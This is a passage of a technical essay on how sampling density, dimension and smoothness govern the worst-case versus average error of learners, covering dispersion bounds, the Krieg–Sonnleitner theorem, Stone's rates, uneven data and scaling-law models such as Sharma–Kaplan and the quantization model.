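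The dispersion of a set of sample points is the volume of the largest axis-parallel box that contains none of them. Some older texts use "dispersion" to mean fill distance. In high dimensions, boxes can take up far more of the task space than balls. The largest ball that fits inside a cube of side 1 fills 0.25% of it in ten dimensions and less than 10^(−1186) of it in 1,000 dimensions. A box that limits only three features, each to a tenth of its range, fills 0.1% of the cube in both cases.

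Reaching every three-feature box takes little data. If we cut each feature's range into tenths, there are 120,000 such boxes with 10 features and about 166 billion with 1,000. By the coupon-collector argument, the expected number of boxes that random points leave empty falls to one at about 11,700 points for 10 features and 25,800 points for 1,000. A hundred times as many features requires only 2.2 times as much data, because the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of boxes.

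### The largest empty box

Dispersion is defined over all boxes, including those that restrict many features only slightly. Let N(ε, d) be the smallest number of points that can be placed so that no empty box has a volume above ε.

For a fixed number of dimensions d, the best possible dispersion is of order 1/N. It can't be smaller, because cutting the cube into N + 1 equal slabs leaves at least one slab with no point. *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set* (Aistleitner, Hinrichs and Rudolf, 2015) includes a construction by Gerhard Larcher that achieves 2^(7d+1)/N. Narrow combinations of features therefore remain empty even with a lot of data. For example, dividing each of seven features into 100 equal intervals gives 10^14 boxes, so a trillion samples leave at least 99% of them empty.

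Aistleitner and colleagues also prove that the dispersion must grow with the number of features:

dispersion ≥ log₂ d / (4(N + log₂ d)).

Their proof starts with a few points, say nine, in 1,000 dimensions. Each feature splits the points into those in the lower half of its range and those in the upper half. Nine points can be split in only 512 ways, so at least two features split them identically. Every point is then low on both features or high on both, so the box that is low on the first and high on the second is empty, and it fills a quarter of the space. Similarly, if all the Welsh examples are about law and none of the English ones are, English legal questions are missing. For larger N, the proof cuts the cube into slabs until one of them holds only a few points, and applies the same argument there.

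The logarithm in this bound is the right rate. *A note on minimal dispersion of point sets in the unit cube* (Sosnovec, 2017) proves that for any fixed ε up to 1/4, a constant times log d points are enough. Above 1/4, the number needed doesn't grow with d.

The proof works because a box that fills more than a tenth of the space can limit at most 21 features to 90% of their range or less, however many features there are. Sosnovec draws points from a grid that stays away from the edges, so a side longer than 90% of the range contains every grid value. Only the shorter sides, of which there are at most 21, can exclude a point, and the number of ways to choose them adds only a multiple of log d.

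Sosnovec's constant is in the hundreds of billions at ε = 1/4. Ullrich and Vybíral (2017), in *An upper bound on the minimal dispersion*, reduce it to about 18,000 with the bound

N(ε, d) ≤ 128 log₂ d × (1 + log₂(1/ε))² / ε².

Trödler, Volec and Vybíral show in *A tight lower bound on the minimal dispersion* (2023) that the square of 1/ε is nearly unavoidable when ε lies between 1/(4√d) and 1/4. The boxes that force it limit one feature tightly and many others slightly. For smaller ε, their *Lower bounds on the minimal dispersion of point sets via cover-free families* (2025) proves a lower bound of order √d/ε.

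### What random samples achieve

Points placed uniformly at random do worse than well-placed ones. *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points* (Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues, 2019) shows that the number of random points needed grows in proportion to d, not log d.

Their argument starts with d random points in d dimensions and the whole cube as the box. Cutting the box just below a point's largest coordinate, in that coordinate's dimension, excludes the point. Each cut removes little volume because the largest coordinate averages d/(d + 1). After d cuts, at least 1/e of the volume is left on average, so a thousand random examples with 1,000 features leave an empty box that averages at least about 37% of the task space. With Sosnovec's method, nine deliberately chosen points are enough to rule out any empty box larger than that.

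The boxes responsible for this linear growth slightly narrow the ranges of hundreds of features. For combinations of exactly three features, the amount of random data needed grows only logarithmically, as calculated above.

According to Litvak and Livshyts (2021), in *New bounds on the minimal dispersion*, random points leave no empty box above ε, with high probability, once their number reaches

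12e × (4d ln ln(8/ε) + ln(1/ε)) / ε.

Litvak and Livshyts add that no analysis of random points could improve this by more than a double logarithm. In *Minimal dispersion on the cube and the torus*, Arman and Litvak (2024) use fewer points in total, 16e × d ln ln(8/ε)/ε. They place some points at random and then add one in each test box that is still empty.

### Ten features and a thousand

The table applies these bounds to a dispersion of 1%, except in the last row, where the target is a sample within 0.1√d of every task. At that distance, the typical (root-mean-square) difference per feature is a tenth of that feature's range.

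| Goal and source of the bound | d = 10 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No empty box above 1%, best placement | at least 120 | at least 240 |
| The same on average, random points (Hinrichs and colleagues) | at least 184 | at least 18,400 |
| Enough points, logarithmic bound (Ullrich and Vybíral) | 248 million | 745 million |
| Enough points, linear bound (Ullrich and Vybíral) | 489,000 | 49 million |
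| Enough random points (Litvak and Livshyts) | 263,000 | 25 million |
| Enough points, partly random (Arman and Litvak) | 83,000 | 8.3 million |
| A sample within 0.1√d of every task, by volume | at least 39,000 | at least 10^385 |

The logarithmic bound only triples between 10 and 1,000 features, but it is the weakest of the upper bounds here. At 1%, it would be tighter than Litvak and Livshyts's bound only above about 47,000 features. The number of well-placed points needed for 1,000 features is between 240 and 8.3 million.

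With ten features, these bounds don't show whether hitting the boxes or covering the space with balls takes more data. With 1,000 features, hitting the boxes is feasible but covering the space is impossible.

### One example in a box

Low dispersion guarantees at least one example in every large box, but not competence throughout the box. In a cube with 1,000 features, two random tasks are typically 12.91 apart, and two from the same three-feature box are typically 12.89 apart. So if the right answer depends on all 1,000 features, the one Welsh legal example about fishing is hardly more useful than any other example. If the answer depends only on the three features that define the box, that example may be enough, because it matches every task in the box to within a tenth of the range on each of them.

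Requiring more examples in each box may enlarge the largest hole less than one would expect. *The minimal k-dispersion of point sets in high-dimensions* (Hinrichs, Prochno and colleagues, 2018) studies the largest box that contains at most k points. Its upper bound is of the same order as Ullrich and Vybíral's as long as k is no more than a constant times √(N log₂ d), which is about 3,000 for N = 1,000,000 points and d = 1,000 features. But the features that don't define a box still vary freely inside it, so even 3,000 examples may all be far from a given task.

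Dispersion also misses holes that don't line up with the chosen features. Sosnovec's nine points all lie on the diagonal of the cube, where every feature has the same value, so they include no example from the half of all tasks in which the first feature is smaller than the second.

### Intrinsic dimension

Real features tend to vary together. A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it varies. If tasks with 1,000 features all lie on a smooth ten-dimensional surface, the laws for the distance to the nearest sample hold with d = 10.

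A low dimension makes halving the mean distance feasible, but it also makes the worst task's distance larger relative to the average. With a million random samples, the largest distance from any task to its nearest sample is about 1.5 times the average for d = 10, but at most about 1.08 times the average for d = 1,000. In a 1,000-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined, the average task is about 8.5 from its nearest sample, and no task can be farther from its nearest sample than the typical distance to a random one, which is 9.1.

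### Reading the dimension from a scaling curve

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose intrinsic dimension as an explanation for scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's average loss as its size or training data grows. They suggest that a network maps its inputs onto a surface of dimension d, called the data manifold, and uses its parameters to divide that surface into small regions.

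With P parameters there are about P regions, each about P^(−1/d) wide. If the network's output is linear within each region and the target is smooth, the error grows as the square of the width and the squared error as its fourth power. The loss then falls as P^(−α), with α = 4/d. The same exponent applies to cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which penalises a model for giving the correct next word a low probability.

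*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the number of training examples. The distance to the nearest of N examples shrinks as N^(−1/d), so the loss should generally fall as N^(−4/d). Both papers explain average loss. If the loss at each task grew as the fourth power of the task's distance to the data, then with a million random data points on a ten-dimensional surface, the worst loss would be about five times the average.

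The theory worked well on artificial tasks. When Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks that used between 2 and 19 input features, 4/α closely matched the measured intrinsic dimension. When the target was a sum of separate functions, the function with the highest dimension determined the exponent, although the measured dimension was the total across all the functions. The dimension that matters for learning can therefore be lower than the dimension of the data.

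Sharma and Kaplan measured intrinsic dimension by comparing the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours inside the trained network. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for 25% of points in two dimensions, but for only 0.1% in ten. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates the dimension above that.

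For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the measured dimension agreed well with 4/α, but Bahri and colleagues found the relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets. For language, the exponent implied 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2 and only about 7 among the words of a single passage. They concluded that one number may not describe the structure of text.

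*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still defends a version of this account, but with d = 2/α. It estimates about 5.7 dimensions from a published curve for language models trained with the best balance of model size and data. This estimate assumes the theory is true, so it can't be used to test the theory. The same formula would reduce Sharma and Kaplan's figure of 53 to about 26.

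The inferred dimension also depends on how the exponent is fitted. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that a fit can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two if it leaves out the loss that no model could remove. That would more than double the inferred dimension. Sharma and Kaplan's formula has no term for this loss.

### Power laws without a manifold

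Barkeshli and colleagues also trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 nodes. Each step went to a randomly chosen neighbour, and neither the network nor the walks contained any power law. The removable part of the loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. The nodes are separate symbols, so the task has no smooth surface to divide up. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for a manifold.

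Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for text without using a dimension. They measure how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer, which gives an exponent γ, and how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, which gives an exponent β.

With N words of training data, random noise in the measured correlations is of order N^(−1/2). The model can therefore detect only correlations stronger than that, which reach back about N^(1/(2β)) words. If it quickly learns to use the context within that range, the removable loss falls as

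N^(−γ/(2β)).

This gives an exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions were consistent with the loss of models trained on those texts, with no fitted parameters. The tests covered contexts of only a few tens of words, so they don't show that the formula holds for the largest models.

In this account, more data lets a model use longer context. The remaining errors would then tend to occur where the right word depends on something much earlier in the text, even if the training data contains many similar passages.

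*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and proposes that general mechanisms fix the exponents, while the data and the architecture change only the constant factors. This conflicts with the manifold account and with Cagnetta and colleagues, whose exponents differ between datasets. If the proposal is correct, the slope of a scaling curve doesn't depend on the dimension of the data, so it can't be used to estimate how far the worst task lies from the nearest sample.

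## How smoothness turns distance into error

How much error a hole in the data causes depends on how fast the right answer can change across it. The simplest assumption is a limit on slope, where the right answers to two tasks a distance r apart differ by at most L × r. A learner that copies the answer from the nearest sample point is then wrong by at most L times the distance to that point. Its average error is at most L times the mean distance, and its worst error is at most L times the fill distance, so both errors shrink at least as fast as the distances do.

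No method can guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the target is 0 at every sample point. Elsewhere it could equal L times the distance to the nearest sample, or minus L times that distance. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so at every task its answer is wrong by at least L times the distance for one of the two targets. If it answers 0 everywhere, its worst error divided by its average error equals the fill distance divided by the mean distance. For random points, this ratio is smaller in higher dimensions.

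A known slope limit also shows where errors could be large. Each sample point puts a ceiling and a floor on the answer at every other task. A learner that answers halfway between the lowest ceiling and the highest floor is wrong by at most half the gap between them. Calculating these ceilings and floors requires knowing an upper limit on the slope in advance, as *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) points out, but nobody has such a limit for most real tasks.

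### More derivatives

Smoother targets allow better guesses between samples. In the earlier x² example, the learner joined neighbouring answers with straight lines, and its error in the middle of a hole was exactly the square of the distance to the nearest sample. When the target has s bounded derivatives, the error typically scales as that distance to the power s.

This follows from Taylor's theorem. Within a radius r of any task, such a function differs from some polynomial of degree s − 1 by at most a constant times r^s. If enough well-spread sample points lie nearby, the learner can work out a suitable polynomial from their answers. With s = 3, the polynomial is a quadratic, which has 15 coefficients in four dimensions and 66 in ten, so the learner needs at least that many samples nearby.

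For N well-placed points in d dimensions, distances shrink as N^(−1/d), so errors shrink as N^(−s/d), where s is the smoothness. Halving the error then takes 2^(d/s) times as much data, so greater smoothness can make up for a high dimension. In ten dimensions, the factor is 1,024 for s = 1, 32 for s = 2 and 4 for s = 5.

However, greater smoothness (larger s) raises the ratio of the worst error to the average. A task twice as far from the data as another has 2^s times the error. With a million random points in ten dimensions and an error equal to distance^s, the worst error is about 1.5 times the average for s = 1 and about 7 times for s = 5.

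### The Krieg–Sonnleitner theorem

So far, the limit on the target's roughness has applied everywhere, but Krieg and Sonnleitner also consider targets whose roughness is limited only on average. They measure roughness with an L_p norm of the target's derivatives up to order s, just as an L_q norm measures error. If p is infinite, no derivative may exceed the limit at any task. If p = 2, the limit applies to the root-mean-square size of the derivatives, so a target can be very rough in a small region if it is smooth elsewhere.

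The theorem covers any set of sample points in a bounded convex space, provided that s is greater than d/p. It gives the error of the best possible method on the hardest target in the class, up to constant factors that don't depend on the points:

- If q ≥ p, the error is of order (fill distance)^(s − d/p + d/q).
- If q < p, the error is of order (L_γ norm of the distance to the nearest sample)^s, with γ = s / (1/q − 1/p).

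In the first case, only the largest hole matters, while in the second, the error depends on all the holes together, and a few large ones may do no harm. For p = infinity and q = 1, γ equals s, so the average error is of the same order as the average of distance^s. For p = q = infinity, the worst error is of order (fill distance)^s. Both results agree with the Taylor argument.

The proof for q < p covers the space with cubes that are small where the data are dense and large where they are sparse. Each cube is just big enough for the samples in and around it to determine a polynomial. The error inside a cube then depends only on the cube's size and how rough the target is within it.

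The theorem gives these rates:

| Limit on roughness | Average error | Worst error, well-placed points | Worst error, random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (p infinite) | N^(−s/d) | N^(−s/d) | (N/ln N)^(−s/d) |
| On average (p finite, above 1) | N^(−s/d) | N^(−s/d + 1/p) | (N/ln N)^(−s/d + 1/p) |

Random points achieve the best possible rate for the average error in both rows. When roughness is limited everywhere, they increase the worst error by a factor of (ln N)^(s/d), which comes from the fill distance of random points. For a million points and s = 3, this factor is 2.2 in ten dimensions and 7.2 in four.

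The lag in the second row is a power of N. It comes from the target's roughness, so placing the sample points better, even in a perfect grid, can't remove it.

The theorem leaves out the constants, and Krieg and Sonnleitner list their dependence on d as an open problem.

### A narrow bump between samples

The slower rate comes from a narrow bump in a region without data. Suppose the target is 0 except within a ball of radius r that contains no sample points, where it rises smoothly to a height A at the centre. Every sampled value is 0, so the learner can't distinguish this bump from a dip of depth A. Whatever it predicts at the centre, its error is at least A in at least one of the two cases.

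The limit on roughness determines how tall the bump can be. Its s-th derivatives are of order A/r^s, but only over a volume of order r^d. Their L_p norm is therefore of order

A × r^(−s) × r^(d/p),

and keeping this below a fixed limit allows a height of

A = r^(s − d/p).

If p is infinite, the height is r^s. If p is finite, the bump can be taller because all the allowed roughness is concentrated in one place. With N well-placed points, the holes have a radius of order N^(−1/d), so the height is of order N^(−s/d + 1/p).

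This calculation also explains why s must exceed d/p. If s were smaller, narrower bumps could be taller, and no amount of data would guarantee a small worst error. For p = 2, the target must have more than d/2 derivatives, so in ten dimensions it must have at least six.

A single bump hardly affects the average error, because it covers only about 1/N of the space. The average error is largest when the target has a bump in every hole. The bumps then share the roughness allowance, so each has a height of only r^s, and the average error is of order N^(−s/d). The hardest target is therefore different for the worst error and the average error. But adding half of each target together gives one with both rates, because a learner that predicts 0 gets both parts wrong.

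### Three derivatives in four dimensions

Let s = 3, d = 4 and p = 2. The average (mean absolute) error then falls as N^(−3/4), and the worst error falls as N^(−3/4 + 1/2) = N^(−1/4). With 10,000 times as much data, the average error falls 1,000-fold, but the worst error falls only 10-fold. Halving the average error takes about 2.5 times as much data, while halving the worst error takes 16 times as much.

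The result depends heavily on p. The table shows how much the errors fall with 10,000 times as much well-placed data.

| Limit on roughness | Fall in average error | Fall in worst error |
|---|---|---|
| p infinite | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| p = 4 | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |
| p = 2 | 1,000-fold | 10-fold |
| p = 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2.2-fold |

The average error falls equally fast in every row, so an experimenter who measures only the average can't tell which row applies. For p = 2, the root-mean-square error also falls 1,000-fold. The lag appears only in L_q norms with q above 2, such as the L_4 norm, which falls 100-fold.

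Random sampling adds a logarithmic factor to the worst-case error. Going from 10,000 to 100 million random points doubles ln N, so for p = 2 the worst error falls about 8-fold instead of 10-fold.

A single large hole can make the worst error fall more slowly. By Krieg and Sonnleitner's criterion, the largest hole in this case can have a radius of order N^(−0.15) without slowing the fall in average error, while the other holes shrink as N^(−0.25). Since the height of the bump is proportional to its radius, the worst error would then fall as N^(−0.15). With 10,000 times as much data, it would fall only 4-fold.

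As in Gans's model, the share of tasks with an error above a tolerance t can shrink much faster than the worst error. That share is at most (r/t)², where r is the root-mean-square error. For a fixed t, when r falls 1,000-fold, this upper bound falls a million-fold.

### When the answers are noisy

These results assume exact answers at the sample points. If the answers contain random noise, the learner has to average over several nearby samples, which slows both rates.

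Within a radius h of a task there are about N × h^d samples. Averaging them reduces the noise to a multiple of (N × h^d)^(−1/2). But a larger radius also makes it harder to approximate the target, which adds an error of order h^s. The two are equal when h is of order N^(−1/(2s + d)), and the error is then of order

N^(−s/(2s + d)).

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this is the best possible rate for every L_q norm with finite q. For the worst error, the best rate is

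(ln N / N)^(s/(2s + d)).

The logarithm appears because the space contains many separate neighbourhoods, and in some of them the noise is unusually large by chance. It would appear even if the sample points were evenly spaced.

For s = 3 and d = 4, 10,000 times as much data reduces the average error only 16-fold when answers are noisy, compared with 1,000-fold when they are exact. The worst error with noisy answers falls about 13-fold as the data grows from 10,000 to 100 million points. Noise therefore slows the decline in average error far more than it separates the worst error from the average. The extra factor in the worst error is always smaller than the square root of ln N, which is 3.7 for a million points.

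*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) uses Stone's rate to estimate how much data a learner needs. With s = 2, a root-mean-square error of ε takes about ε^(−7) samples in ten dimensions and ε^(−52) in a hundred. Without noise, the exponents would be −5 and −50. Noise always adds 2 to the size of the exponent, because averaging random noise down to ε takes about 1/ε² observations. In a hundred dimensions this matters little, because the number of samples needed is infeasible even without noise.

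Ordinary methods can reach Stone's rate for the worst error. *Optimal Uniform Convergence Rates for Sieve Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Regression* (2013) proves this for least-squares fits with splines or wavelets, if d is at most 2s and very large noise values are rare enough. If the noise can't exceed a known limit, *Lipschitz Interpolation* obtains a worst-error rate that is again within a logarithmic factor of the best rate for the root-mean-square error.

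Stone's theorem assumes that the target's roughness is limited everywhere, so it applies to the case where p is infinite. It doesn't rule out a power-law lag for targets that are very rough in a few places.

### The bump moves as N grows

A serious objection to using the bump as a prediction about a real learner is that the bound changes the target as N grows, while a real learner faces the same target throughout training. The bump has to sit in a hole in the data, and new data eventually fill that hole, so the bound for a larger N uses a different target with a narrower bump somewhere else.

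A learning curve plots error against the amount of data. The bound's slow rate of N^(−1/4) describes the upper edge of the curves for a whole family of bumps, and the curve for a single fixed bump doesn't have to follow it. In a four-dimensional space of volume 1, a ball of radius 0.1 contains on average one of every 2,000 random samples. With a few hundred samples, a learner will probably miss a bump of this size, and its worst error stays at the full height of the bump. Once many samples have landed inside, the worst error falls at the full rate for a smooth function. The curve for this bump is therefore flat at first and then steep.

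Learning theory has the same problem. Its standard framework, PAC learning, gives guarantees that hold for every possible data distribution. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) points out that the worst distribution in these guarantees can change with the number of examples, whereas a learning curve always belongs to one fixed distribution.

*On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) shows how worst-case results can mislead about a fixed distribution. In the problem it studies, a seller sets a price after seeing what n past buyers would have paid. The standard impossibility results use a different distribution for each n, always with only two possible valuations. But if any one of these distributions is held fixed, the seller's loss falls exponentially as n grows.

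They also show that the objection sometimes fails. If the buyers' valuations can follow any distribution for which some finite price is best, the best guaranteed rate is about 1/√n. For any pricing method and any rate faster than this, there is one fixed distribution on which the method misses that rate for infinitely many n.

Results for classification are similarly mixed. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, 2020) considers learners that can, in principle, classify every example correctly. For a fixed distribution, their error can fall only exponentially, in proportion to 1/N, or arbitrarily slowly. *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning* (Antos and Lugosi, 1998) covers several classes, including half-spaces, balls and some neural networks. It shows that for each class, some fixed concept and distribution keep the error above a constant times k/N for infinitely many sample sizes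 N, where k is the number of parameters. These results all concern average error, so they don't establish how the worst error over tasks behaves.

### Fixed targets with a slow worst error

Kon and Plaskota (2012), in *On Some Integrated Approaches to Inference*, give a more general answer that also covers the worst error. They consider a learner that receives exact answers one at a time at preselected sample points. For a fixed target, the learner's error can always fall at least as fast as the bound for the hardest target, but it can't be guaranteed to fall much faster. If we multiply that bound by any sequence that tends to zero, however slowly, then for any method there is a fixed target whose error doesn't fall faster than the product.

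We can picture such a target as a sum of infinitely many bumps, each narrower and lower than the last. Whenever the data reveal one bump, others are still hidden. The result doesn't show that the error is close to the bound at every N, or that such targets are common.

If p is finite, the worst error for a fixed target always falls faster than the bound of N^(−s/d + 1/p), but possibly only a little faster. In Krieg and Sonnleitner's proof, the error near a task depends on the target's roughness in a small cube around it. As the data become denser, the cubes shrink, and the share of a fixed target's roughness inside any one of them goes to zero.

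Even simple fixed targets can have a large lag. One example is income tax with a rate that rises at a certain threshold, where the tasks are incomes and the right answer is the tax due. A learner that joins its samples with straight lines makes errors only in the hole that contains the threshold. If that hole has length h, the error at the threshold is at most proportional to h, and the average error over all incomes is at most proportional to h². With N samples, the worst error therefore falls roughly as 1/N and the average as 1/N², so their ratio grows in proportion to N.

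In this example, the error depends on the hole around the threshold, which averages about 2/N in length, and not on the longest hole on the line. Random sampling therefore doesn't add a logarithm.

Similarly, in four dimensions, let the target be the distance to one fixed task, raised to the power 1.1. Its third derivatives become infinite at that task, but their root-mean-square size is finite. For a learner that fits local quadratics to well-placed data, the average error falls as N^(−0.75) and the worst error as N^(−0.275). With 10,000 times as much data, the average error falls 1,000-fold and the worst error about 13-fold, which is close to the bound.

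These two examples depend on the method as well as the target. A method designed for tax thresholds could extend the straight lines on either side until they met, and it would make no error if given exact answers. Kon and Plaskota's theorem applies to any method, although the difficult target may differ between methods.

The logarithmic loss from random data doesn't need a moving target either, since it appeared earlier for the fixed target x².

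### Targets drawn at random

Another way to avoid choosing the hardest target is to draw one at random. Tuo and Wang (2019), in *Kriging Prediction with Isotropic Matérn Correlations*, study targets drawn from a Gaussian process, a type of random function that includes smoother versions of the Brownian path in Gans's model. A parameter ν sets how smooth the targets are, and the learner predicts each answer from the target's exact values at the sample points.

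When the samples are evenly spread and the learner assumes the correct smoothness, the average error falls as N^(−ν/d) and the worst error as N^(−ν/d) × √(ln N). Tuo and Wang prove that neither rate can be improved.

The extra factor is 3.7 at a million points. It arises because, even with evenly spread samples, the target strays unusually far from the learner's prediction somewhere, as on a Brownian path. There is no power-law lag, because these random functions are about equally rough everywhere, unlike functions whose roughness is concentrated at a bump or a tax threshold.

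How evenly the target's roughness is spread therefore determines whether the worst error lags behind the average error by a logarithmic factor or by a power of N. For language models, we don't know how smooth the target is or where it is rough, so we can't use the theorems to predict which gap will occur.

Tuo and Wang also examine what happens when the learner assumes that the target is smoother than it is. If the samples are evenly spread, this doesn't slow either rate. Otherwise, their guarantee gets worse as the mesh ratio grows. The mesh ratio is the fill distance divided by half the distance between the two closest samples. For random points, the closest pair is only about N^(−2/d) apart, so the mesh ratio grows roughly as N^(1/d). If the learner then assumes twice the true smoothness, the upper bound on the error no longer shrinks with more data, though the actual error may still fall.

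## Uneven data and the thinnest region

The results so far for random data assume that sample points are equally likely to land anywhere in the task space. Text is much less even. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what language models learn from their training data, includes counts of how often hyperlinks mention each entity in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. Of the 4.3 million entities with at least one such mention, 74% have ten or fewer, and only 0.3% have more than 1,000.

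With data this uneven, the average error depends mostly on regions with plenty of data, while the worst error usually occurs in the region with the least data, unless the right answers are simpler there.

### The least likely ball

Take all the balls of radius r in the task space, and let Φ(r) be the probability that a random sample lands in the least likely one. As in the coupon collector's problem, N samples are likely to hit all the balls only if this probability is at least of order (ln N)/N. Reznikov and Saff prove that the fill distance is, up to constants, at most the radius r at which

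Φ(r) = (ln N)/N.

For even data, Φ(r) is proportional to r^d, which gives the earlier rate of (ln N/N)^(1/d). For uneven data, the bound depends only on the thinnest part of the space, so samples that land elsewhere don't reduce it. The bound gives the true rate if the tasks whose surroundings are this thinly sampled have a positive total probability. If there is only one such task, the logarithm can disappear from the rate.

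Their isolated task, which samples never reach, is the extreme case. Φ(r) is zero for small r, so the hole never closes. But suppose one sample in 1,001 lands on that task on average. The chance that every sample misses it is then 37% after 1,000 samples and 0.005% after 10,000. A single sample is enough to cover the task fully, and the fill distance is then only 0.1% larger than it would be without the task.

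### Density that fades towards an edge

Examples probably become scarce gradually more often than they stop abruptly, as with longer and longer documents. Suppose that near an edge of the task space the density is proportional to t^a, where t is the distance from the edge. A ball of radius r at the edge has a volume of order r^d and a density of order r^a, so a sample lands in it with a probability of order r^(d+a). The samples are likely to have hit the ball once N × r^(d+a) reaches about 1. This leaves a hole of radius about

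N^(−1/(d+a)).

The hole shrinks as if the space had d + a dimensions instead of d. In two or more dimensions, a hole can form in many places along the edge, so the size of the largest one also includes a factor of (ln N)^(1/(d+a)).

If samples are drawn from the interval 0 to 1 with density 2t, they are sparsest near 0, and each lands within r of 0 with probability r². With a million samples, the average spacing is 0.000001, but the gap between 0 and the nearest sample is 0.0009 on average. Halving the average spacing takes twice as much data, while halving the gap at 0 takes four times as much.

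The table gives the approximate size of the largest hole for a million samples, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Density near the edge | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (a = 0) | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Fades as t (a = 1) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Fades as t² (a = 2) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In ten dimensions, the fading hardly matters because the holes are already large. A density that falls faster than any power of t makes the hole shrink more slowly. If the density is proportional to e^(−1/t) on a line, the hole shrinks roughly as 1/ln N, so halving it requires squaring the amount of data.

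The mean distance to the nearest sample can hide a thin region. On a line of length 1, if tasks come from the same distribution as the samples, this mean is close to 1/(2N) for both even data and data with density 2t. Distances are larger where data are thin, but proportionally fewer tasks fall there. With a million samples, the fill distance is about 1,800 times the mean distance for density 2t and 14 times for even data.

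### A region with a small share of the data

If a region receives a share ε of N samples, the learner has about εN points there. Unless it can use what it has learned elsewhere, it performs in that region as if those points were its whole training set. If error generally falls as N^(−s/d), the error in the region is of order (εN)^(−s/d). The rate is the same, but reaching a given error takes 1/ε times as much total data as it would if all the data fell inside the region. A fixed shortage therefore multiplies the worst error by a constant, whereas a density that falls to zero changes the exponent.

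How much thin data increases distances depends on dimension. If a region has a thousandth of the density it would have with even data, its distances to the nearest sample are 1,000 times as large on a line, about 32 times on a plane and 10 times in three dimensions. In ten dimensions, they are only about twice as large, because 1,000^(1/10) is about 2. For a target with two bounded derivatives, doubling the distance makes the error about four times as large.

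But if we collect more data in the same proportions, we need a thousand times as much to remove even this factor of two. This is a reason to add data directly to thin regions.

When εN is small, a region can also be empty by chance. A region that receives three samples on average will receive none about 5% of the time, so about 50 out of 1,000 such regions would be empty.

### Large in distance or large in probability

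In the example with density 2t, the hole at the edge is about 900 times as long as the average spacing. A new task from the same distribution still lands in it only about once in a million draws, no more often than in an average hole.

In high dimensions, holes in the data shrink much faster when measured by probability than when measured by distance. Reznikov and Saff compare the two measures on a d-dimensional sphere. Placing a sample within distance r of every task takes on the order of r^(−d) points, but placing one in every ball of probability ε takes only on the order of 1/ε. If the points are random, both counts increase by a logarithmic factor. In ten dimensions, halving r therefore takes about 1,000 times as many points, while halving ε takes about twice as many.

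Probability is the better measure for average error when users' tasks resemble the training data. Distance matters more to someone who needs a guarantee for every task or is looking for failures. It also matters when the mix of tasks changes, because a hole that contained one task in a million during training could contain one in ten at a specialist firm.

If the answers to neighbouring tasks are unrelated, a nearby sample doesn't help, and competence on each task depends on how often that task itself appears in the data.

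### Separate skills

Suppose the task space consists of separate facts or skills, like people's birthdays, where knowing one doesn't help with the others. Each task requires exactly one fact or skill, and the learner either has it or fails completely. Let the frequency of the k-th most common skill be proportional to k^(−(1+α)) for some positive α. This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes how often different words occur.

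If learning a skill takes τ examples, N examples are enough for every skill with a frequency above τ/N. These are the n most common skills, with n of order (N/τ)^(1/(1+α)). The average error is the total frequency of the remaining skills, which is of order n^(−α). It therefore falls as

N^(−α/(1+α)).

The worst error stays at its maximum until the learner has the rarest skill. The table shows this for 10,000 skills, with α = 1 and τ = 100.

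| Examples | Skills learned | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 100 million | 780 | 0.07% | 100% |
| 10 billion | 7,800 | 0.002% | 100% |
| 16.5 billion | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Just before the last skill is learned, the average error is about six in a billion. Since each failure is total, the tail share equals the average error and also falls only as a power of N. In Gans's model, the tail share falls exponentially because more data makes every hole smaller.

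The share of facts that appear only once in the data gives an idea of how much is missing. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, we should expect a model with no further training to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This prediction draws on an old statistical estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations that have occurred only once. The prediction applies to facts that a model can't work out from other facts because they follow no pattern.

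### The quantization model of scaling

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model's average loss falls smoothly because it averages over many separate skills, each learned suddenly. They called these skills "quanta" and assumed that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the removable loss falls as P^(−α) with P parameters and as N^(−α/(1+α)) with N examples.

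The first test used an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The rarest subtask made up about one example in 17,000. As the training data grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the average loss of small networks fell roughly as predicted, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly.

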